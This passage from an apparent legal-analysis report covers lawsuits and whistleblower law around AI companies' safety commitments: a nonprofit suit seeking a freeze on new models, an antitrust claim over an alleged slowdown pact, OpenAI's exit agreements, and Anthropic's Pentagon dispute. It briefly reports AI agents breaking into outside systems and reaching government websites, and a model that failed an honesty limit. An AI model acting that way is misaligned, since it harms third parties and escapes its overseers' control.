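
A company generally can't exclude its own statements as hearsay, and a chief executive's statements usually count as the company's. But some of the quotations are weak admissions because they predate the company's AI work. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but OpenAI did not exist until that December. Musk made his remark about the demon in 2014, when SpaceX had no AI business.

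The most damaging passage comes from an amended share filing dated 10 November, two days before the lawsuit. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic was writing about its own business, in a document for which it is legally liable.

Such statements matter because they show what a company knew. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a public nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The AI executives' warnings would make knowledge the easiest thing for the nonprofits to prove. But lead paint had been poisoning children for decades, and the worst harms in the AI complaint haven't happened. Amodei's 25% also covers everything that could go wrong with AI, whoever builds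 it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, which is roughly what Anthropic's lawyers would need to tell the judge.

Voluntary commitments are more useful to the companies than to the plaintiffs here. The nonprofits allege that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. The developers can cite their safety frameworks in response, and OpenAI and Anthropic can also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. EconoTimes reports that the accord calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training, but has no mandatory timetable or sanction. If a company relied on its framework, the nonprofits could reply by citing any departure from it, such as xAI's release of a model that had failed the framework's honesty limit. A broken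 commitment would weaken the company's defence, even though it wasn't the reason for the suit.

The case also gives executives a reason to keep quiet about AI's risks. The complaint quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on "safety concerns" and keeping control of superintelligence, but his remarks are much milder than Amodei's estimate, which makes the case against Meta harder to argue. A company that sells shares can't stay entirely silent, though, because it has to warn its investors.

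### Standing by spending money

Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, and no AI company took any from the nonprofits. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from each company's models.

California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to doctors outside it, and it threatened to drop those who kept doing so. The association, which represents doctors, spent at least 200 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members. The court reasoned that staff time costs money, so an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice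 that threatens its existing mission. Resources spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit don't count.

This rule fits some of the four plaintiffs better than others. The companies will probably say that the Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about dangerous AI and would have spent the money anyway. The Irreplaceable Education Fund has a clearer claim because it says it moved resources away from other work. Only one of the four needs standing for the case to go ahead.

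All four would probably fail in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that medical groups could not sue over the government's approval of an abortion pill just because they had spent money opposing it, since an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". That ruling concerns limits on the federal courts' power and doesn't bind California's courts.

The *Aetna* rule could also help a nonprofit enforce an ordinary safety commitment. The chatbot subscriber who learns of a skipped test has trouble showing that it cost her money. A watchdog group that already tracked AI companies' promises, and then spent weeks of staff time investigating the skipped test and warning the public, could prove its loss more easily. If the developer had promised the test in its SB 53 framework, the group could sue over the breach, as a subscriber might, and ask the court to order the test. Nobody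 appears to have brought such a case, but the group would be requesting far less from a judge than a freeze on AI development.

### The companies' likely defences

A day after the suit, no defendant had filed a response, and Meta declined to comment. The companies' best defence is probably that legislators should decide whether to halt AI development. California courts may decline a UCL case that would require a judge to settle complex questions of economic policy or do a regulator's job, and this one plainly would. In SB 53, the state's legislators chose published frameworks and incident reports over a ban, and President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

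The nonprofits can cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court held that legislators shield a practice from the UCL only if they actually permit it, not if they merely fail to ban it. That answers the argument that SB 53 occupies the field, but a judge could still prefer to wait for Congress, where Democrats who want AI regulation won control in November.

Free speech is a weaker defence. A model's main output is text, so the companies can argue that an order against releasing a model restricts expression. SpaceX's AI business has made similar arguments against state laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the company's claims that Colorado's act violates the First Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague. However, the order the nonprofits want would govern how companies build and release products, and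 the judge in the Character.AI case declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The companies could also argue that the nonprofits are punishing executives for speaking about a public issue. California has a fast procedure for dismissing suits that target such speech. But in 2017 its Supreme Court limited the procedure to claims in which the speech itself is the alleged wrong, and here the executives' warnings are only evidence.

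Free speech arguments may do more damage to the laws that support safety commitments. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear other disclosure requirements could be undone if SpaceX wins on appeal in its challenge to California's training-data law. SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks would be an obvious next target.

Vagueness is a serious problem for the order as drafted. An injunction has to tell companies what it forbids, because they can be held in contempt of court for disobeying it. The order doesn't settle whether a new model would be "more capable" if it were better at chemistry but worse at writing code, or equally good but much cheaper to run. The baseline for comparison would also include models that companies had built but not released, which outsiders can't examine. The nonprofits could fix some of these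 problems by specifying tests and scores.

The order's breadth would be harder to defend. The hacking incidents at the start of the complaint all involved OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a judge might wonder why Meta should stop developing AI because of them. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. Hetzscholdt also objects that the complaint tends to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. People can't predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but they manage the risks through testing and monitoring. The order would also leave every other developer, including those in China, free to continue.

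Public enforcers have asked OpenAI for less. Florida wants a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, and the eight states that sued in October want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until more safeguards were in place. No judge had ordered the pause, and Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

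The nonprofits would also struggle to secure a freeze while the case was pending, because California normally requires a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond covering the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits couldn't cover several weeks of lost business at five of the world's most valuable companies. A judge who took their evidence seriously would be more likely to order stricter containment of agents, after a trial, than to stop development.

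### The alleged deal of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of an illegal agreement.

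The subscribers pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent everyone in the country who does. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that customers get less for their money when rivals slow down together. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

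Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, two of which are especially useful to them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so Anthropic evidently saw the legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

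The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no ruling appears to have been reported. They will presumably deny any agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Four rivals endorsing the same proposal on the same day is stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone. But nobody had said in public how much each company would slow down, for how long, or how the others would check. Altman may also have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

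Proving harm would be even harder. The subscribers sued before the alleged deal had much time to delay anything. To collect damages, they would have to show which better models they would have had without the deal, and when. They could seek an injunction based on threatened harm alone.

### When competitors may agree on safety

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. How a court would treat a joint safety commitment depends on what the companies agreed:

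| What rival developers agree to do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Tell one another about dangerous behaviour and failed safeguards | Usually lawful, if they don't also share prices or product plans |
| Run the same safety tests and publish the results | Usually lawful, like other industry standards |
| Release no model that fails a shared test | Rule of reason; riskier if the companies could use the test against a smaller rival |
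| Delay all new models for six months, or cap their abilities | Riskiest; a court might treat it as a limit on output |

A good motive isn't a legal defense for an agreement to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good, and a defendant couldn't try to prove otherwise for a particular industry. Anyone defending a joint AI slowdown would be tempted to argue that the race itself is dangerous, which is close to the engineers' argument.

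The Justice Department has also treated slower technical progress as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 it accused the big American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by accepting restrictions on such cooperation. The comparison is unflattering to companies that want time to make safety improvements, because the car makers were delaying one, but a customer could say that both groups agreed not to compete on new technology.

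A shared promise to test every model before release would therefore probably be lawful, even if it delayed some releases by a few days, but a shared promise to wait half a year probably would not be. The subscribers' legal theory is stronger than their evidence that anyone made such a promise.

### Anthropic's delay, taken alone

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next model by moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial"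 in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The ban on restrictive agreements doesn't apply to a decision one company makes alone. Delaware's public benefit law also protects Anthropic's directors if a delay costs stockholders money. So a company that wants to slow down is safest acting alone, without asking its rivals to follow.

Amodei did ask them to follow, in September, and the subscribers may argue that the delay carried out the alleged deal. Courts see a sign of agreement when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. By that reasoning, the more a safety measure would hurt a company acting alone, the more suspicious it looks. OpenAI, another of the four defendants, had also paused some training. But both companies have other explanations. OpenAI announced its pause after Florida went to court, and Anthropic says it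 wanted better security. If Google and SpaceX kept to their usual pace, that would also count against a deal.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude without proving that anyone accepted it. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to tell its only rival how they could end a price war. An essay about catastrophic risk is a much more sympathetic invitation, but executives who write one should describe what their own company will do and leave requests for common limits to the government.

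Outsiders had no way to enforce the delay, because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier and could have started training in December without breaking a duty to anyone. Investors might have a different kind of claim, because Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before the announcement. If the company had already decided on the delay and left it out of the prospectus, buyers might call that a material omission, provided the news lowered the share price.

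A delay by one company also adds very little safety. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Restraint by a single company is therefore the least effective kind as well as the legally safest, which explains why the companies keep asking for permission to act together.

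### What government clearance could do

In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme and accepted it. The court held that only approval in a form Congress had authorised would protect them. By that standard, signing the White House Accord doesn't entitle companies to coordinate anything that antitrust law would otherwise forbid.

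Companies already have several formal ways to limit their antitrust risk. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, but a favourable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers. Companies that register a joint research venture under a 1984 law are judged under the rule of reason and pay only actual damages if they lose, but the law was written for joint research and fits a joint slowdown badly. The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and participants who act within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies.

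Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is surely right about shared tests and warnings, but less clearly so about a limit on development, the part of Amodei's proposal that the subscribers attack. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can identify genuine safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance.

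The companies are unlikely to get a full antitrust exemption soon. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a shared limit on the pace of development would favor the companies already ahead. There would be less reason for it if a public body set the limit and outsiders checked it.

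Companies that obey the same law or court order haven't agreed on anything, so if the nonprofits won their injunction, the subscribers could not treat obedience as a conspiracy. A settlement would be riskier for the companies, because five rivals that accepted the same cap on their models to end the nonprofits' suit would have made the sort of agreement the subscribers say already exists.

### Who gains from each lawsuit

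The nonprofits can't win damages under the UCL. They are funded by people who support their mission, and a lawsuit against five famous companies can attract support even if it fails. That may help explain why they asked for a freeze instead of a remedy a judge could grant more easily. California courts can order a losing defendant to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who enforces an important public right, sometimes even when the defendant concedes before judgment, so a partial success could still cover the nonprofits' costs.

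One of their law firms is itself a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which joined Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in defending California's training-data law. Lawyers like these have less reason than injury lawyers to give up a change in conduct for a larger payment, or to accept a modest deal, so the companies may find it harder to settle with them.

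The subscribers' lawyers could earn a lot of money. A successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the actual loss, plus legal fees. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies would owe $360 million. Lawyers who received a quarter of that would make $90 million. OpenAI's arbitration terms may shrink the class, because the Supreme Court enforced a ban on class actions in a 2013 antitrust case.

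The lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a defence of safety. He told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety. But the suit would compensate subscribers for delays in getting better models, and its four named plaintiffs would represent millions of customers, including any who wanted the companies to slow down.

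## OpenAI's exit agreements and its employees as enforcers

A developer's employees may know the same day that it skipped a promised test, while subscribers, investors and injured users usually learn late, if at all. Employees therefore start with more evidence than any other private enforcer, but until May 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a strong reason to keep quiet after they left.

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay was equity, a stake in the company that "vests" (becomes the employee's own) in stages. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people who resigned had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. According to the passages reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach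 it.

### Sixty days to sign

Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published the documents. They included a separation letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units". The founding papers of the company that handled staff equity let OpenAI cancel the equity of anyone who did not sign and reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023.

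Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the signatures as a sign that Altman knew about the clause, though chief executives sign many documents they haven't read. But Kwon admitted that the clause had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

OpenAI also put heavy pressure on departing employees to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days to accept long and complicated terms. One who refused and hired a lawyer received new documents, which would have shut him out of future share sales instead of cancelling his equity. OpenAI was privately held, so staff could turn equity into cash mainly through sales the company organised.

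The agreement was probably weaker legally than it looked, because a contract needs each side to give something and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they already owned. A former employee who commented on the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had signed, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But employees had only a week to decide, and few people would risk their savings on the agreement being unenforceable.

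### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Anyone OpenAI had promised not to criticize in return therefore stayed bound. On share sales, OpenAI said only that it did not expect to start treating former employees differently.

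OpenAI's retreat took six days and required no lawsuit. Current employees were angry too, and their own money was at stake. A skipped safety test costs employees no money, so it is less likely to unite them.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and it allowed the people who had signed those agreements to speak. It later promised in its scaling policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly, though it can change that promise, like the rest of the policy.

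### The complaint to the SEC

An SEC rule forbids companies, private ones included, to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In mid-2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had broken this rule. Their law firm summarises four allegations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

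- The ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. They had a good precedent in the SEC's 2015 case against the engineering contractor KBR. The SEC fined KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to change the wording and the agency knew of nobody the statement had silenced.

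Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, wrote to Altman in August 2024 to request the revised agreements and ask how many times staff had sought permission to talk to federal authorities (Grassley 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. Even a fine would have protected only the right to report securities violations to the government, and most of what worried OpenAI's safety staff was not a securities violation.

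### The right-to-warn letter and the brief in Musk's case

Thirteen current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, had raised that problem in an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, they wrote, but nobody yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

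1. no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation through vested pay;
2. an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. freedom to raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
4. no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers were asking for more voluntary commitments, which they would have been no better able to enforce than the existing ones. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

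Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made one specific complaint in the interviews that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then acknowledged that it had tried out an early version in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it. The allegation was largely right, but it became public more than a year after the test.

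In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, four of whom had signed the letter, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if its nonprofit gave up control of the business, and that the company had cited that control when recruiting them. A year earlier, anyone bound by the exit agreement might have risked their equity by signing such a brief. A friend of the court can only inform the judge, and can't demand documents, ask for an order or appeal. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

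### Why staff can't sue over the promise itself

An employee who learns of a broken safety commitment can disclose it, sue if the company retaliates, or put pressure on managers by leaving. Employees can almost never sue to enforce the commitment itself, because the company made it to governments or the public and an ordinary employment contract doesn't repeat it. A staff policy might repeat it, but employers can change their policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court let a telephone company drop a promise of job security to its managers, provided that it gave reasonable notice and took away nothing they had already earned.

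Employees who own shares can sue as stockholders, but at OpenAI they would together need to own 2% of the company, and the special stock Anthropic gives its employees carries votes only on certain matters. Consumer law doesn't help employees either, because they lose no money when their company skips a test.

A fraud claim is one conceivable exception. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the same court let a man sue his employer for fraud because it had persuaded him to move from New York to Los Angeles with false assurances about its finances and his job security. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI because it had pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research could try a similar argument. She would have to prove that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, and if she won, she would get compensation for her own losses, not computing resources for her team. Nobody appears to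 have brought such a claim.

### What California protects

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. Until 2026 it was little use to AI safety staff, because a company that skipped a promised test usually broke no law. SB 53 changed that for large developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the statute now protects any employee, whatever her job, who reports that such a developer has broken its safety framework or lied about following it.

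SB 53 gives more protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines with a high threshold for casualties or damage. It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

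A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors other than anyone a report accuses. According to the text on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover legal fees and ask for a quick injunction, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from reporting.

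The act leaves large gaps. It does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, but legislators removed contractors from the protections in the last round of amendments, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The staff of independent evaluators have no protection either. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the main deterrent.

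### What a stock market listing changes

Federal securities law helps employees who report a safety problem only if it is also a problem for investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report, even just to a supervisor, what they reasonably believe to be fraud on stockholders or a breach of SEC rules. It covers listed companies and their subsidiaries and contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Staff of a private developer such as OpenAI gain this protection if the company goes public.

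The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, and it offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, but only if they reported to the SEC first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled against an executive who said his employer had fired him for reporting violations to senior managers, because he had never told the SEC. An engineer who is fired after raising a concern only with her boss therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

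Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The tip has to help the case, so the SEC (2026) turned down a claimant who sent one about 30 months after the agency posted notice of the finished case.

### An engineer and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for a large, listed AI developer that wrote in its SB 53 framework, "We will test every model before release". She finds that nobody tested the newest model, although the company has stated in a published summary that it was tested.

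| What she does | Does the law protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes | She reasonably believes that the company has broken SB 53 |
| Uses the anonymous internal channel | Yes, if she is a covered employee; probably also if not | The law doesn't stop the company from working out who she is |
| Tells California's attorney general | Yes | Same reason as telling her manager |
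| Tells the SEC | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company misled investors | Federal law; she could also earn an award |
| Refuses to sign a false statement that the test took place | Yes | California protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts |
| Gives documents to a reporter or a watchdog group | Not expressly | SB 53 covers reports to authorities and within the company |
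| Gives documents to lawyers who are suing the company | Generally no, unless a court orders her to | Same reason as for a reporter |

Her protection also depends on where the company made the promise. If the promise appeared only in a speech, or in a voluntary policy separate from the SB 53 framework, skipping the test may be legal. She could still report the false summary, but if the company had published nothing about the test, she would be protected only if she were a covered employee who reasonably feared a catastrophe.

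After the employee reports the breach, the attorney general decides whether to act, and could seek up to $1 million from the company or do nothing. If the company fires her, she may recover her job, lost pay and legal fees, but the court would be ruling on how the company treated her and would have no reason to order the test.

### Two dismissals

The clearest retaliation claim so far comes from Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures Kim wanted, although Musk expected xAI to have them. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026, and no outcome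 appears to have been reported.

xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on the older law, which protects reports of illegality. His complaint therefore doesn't just call the company's chatbot, Grok, dangerous. It alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

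In the other, less clear case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to what she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think it would be almost impossible to prove that her firing was retaliation. California's burden of proof is easier for employees to meet than that suggests, but she would first have to show that the law protects her warnings, and it may not protect an objection to a risky but lawful launch.

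### The bill in Congress

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of this difficulty. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law and the danger fell below California's threshold of 50 casualties. Companies could not use non-disclosure agreements or compulsory arbitration against them.

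Gitau and colleagues support the bill but see several weaknesses in it. It covers a report of danger only if the company failed to respond appropriately, so a developer could cite almost any response as a defence. It covers reports of illegal conduct only if the conduct broke federal law, so an engineer who reported a breach of an SB 53 framework would also have to show that the breach was dangerous. It doesn't protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or the staff of outside evaluators.

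Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

### What it costs to speak

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. Stock plans also discourage staff who have no such agreement from leaving or speaking out, because they lose unvested equity when they leave and a scandal could reduce the value of the rest. Former employees made this point to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI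 players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Within weeks, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $157 billion.

SEC awards can be comparable to these sums. If the agency collected $20 million from a developer for misleading investors about its tests, the engineer would receive between $2 million and $6 million. But such cases take years, most tips earn no award, and the SEC does not appear to have brought a case over a broken safety framework. SB 53 does not provide for awards.

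She would also risk her career, because only a few companies build frontier models and they hire from one another. Engineers on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Confidentiality terms still bind her. Federal law shields someone who gives trade secrets to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but not someone who posts them online.

Some employees speak to reporters anyway, and other enforcers use what they say. In July 2024 OpenAI staff told the Washington Post that the company had "squeezed" its safety tests of GPT-4o. Adam Raine's parents later made the same allegation in their lawsuit. The employees could not have brought that claim themselves, but the Raines would have known much less about the tests without them.

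### When staff leave, or threaten to

Employees can resign without a lawyer, and resignations sometimes coincide with change. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that went viral. Days later Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman agreed. Other events that month may also explain their statements. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. It cites a New York Times report that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. OpenAI paused its most capable training runs after its agents had reached government websites.

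Other resignations had no visible effect. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* on 16 February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the past week. Eight days later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. People who resign over safety also leave behind colleagues who are, on average, less worried about it.

A threat to leave is far more powerful when nearly all employees make it. In November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter, and the board agreed to reinstate Altman within days.

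The directors had said only that Altman was "not consistently candid". Many employees who signed the letter may have believed that such a badly explained dismissal was wrecking the mission, so the letter was not a vote against safety. Still, the staff defeated directors whose legal duty was to put that mission ahead of profit, using the strongest pressure AI employees have ever applied. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened to derail a planned sale of their shares. After Altman returned, the sale went through at a valuation of more than $80 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

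## Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

Employees can rarely sue over a broken safety promise because the company didn't make the promise to them. A contract partner is in a better position to sue, since a safety term in a contract binds whoever agreed to it. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over two such terms. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed, and Anthropic refused.

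### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the companies that provided it to the Pentagon through their platforms had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The military version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always contained the two limits. The Pentagon did not seem troubled by them at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

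Anthropic could not enforce the limits by technical means, so it depended on the Pentagon to honor them. It could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

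Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that might sabotage its systems.

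### Each side's reasons

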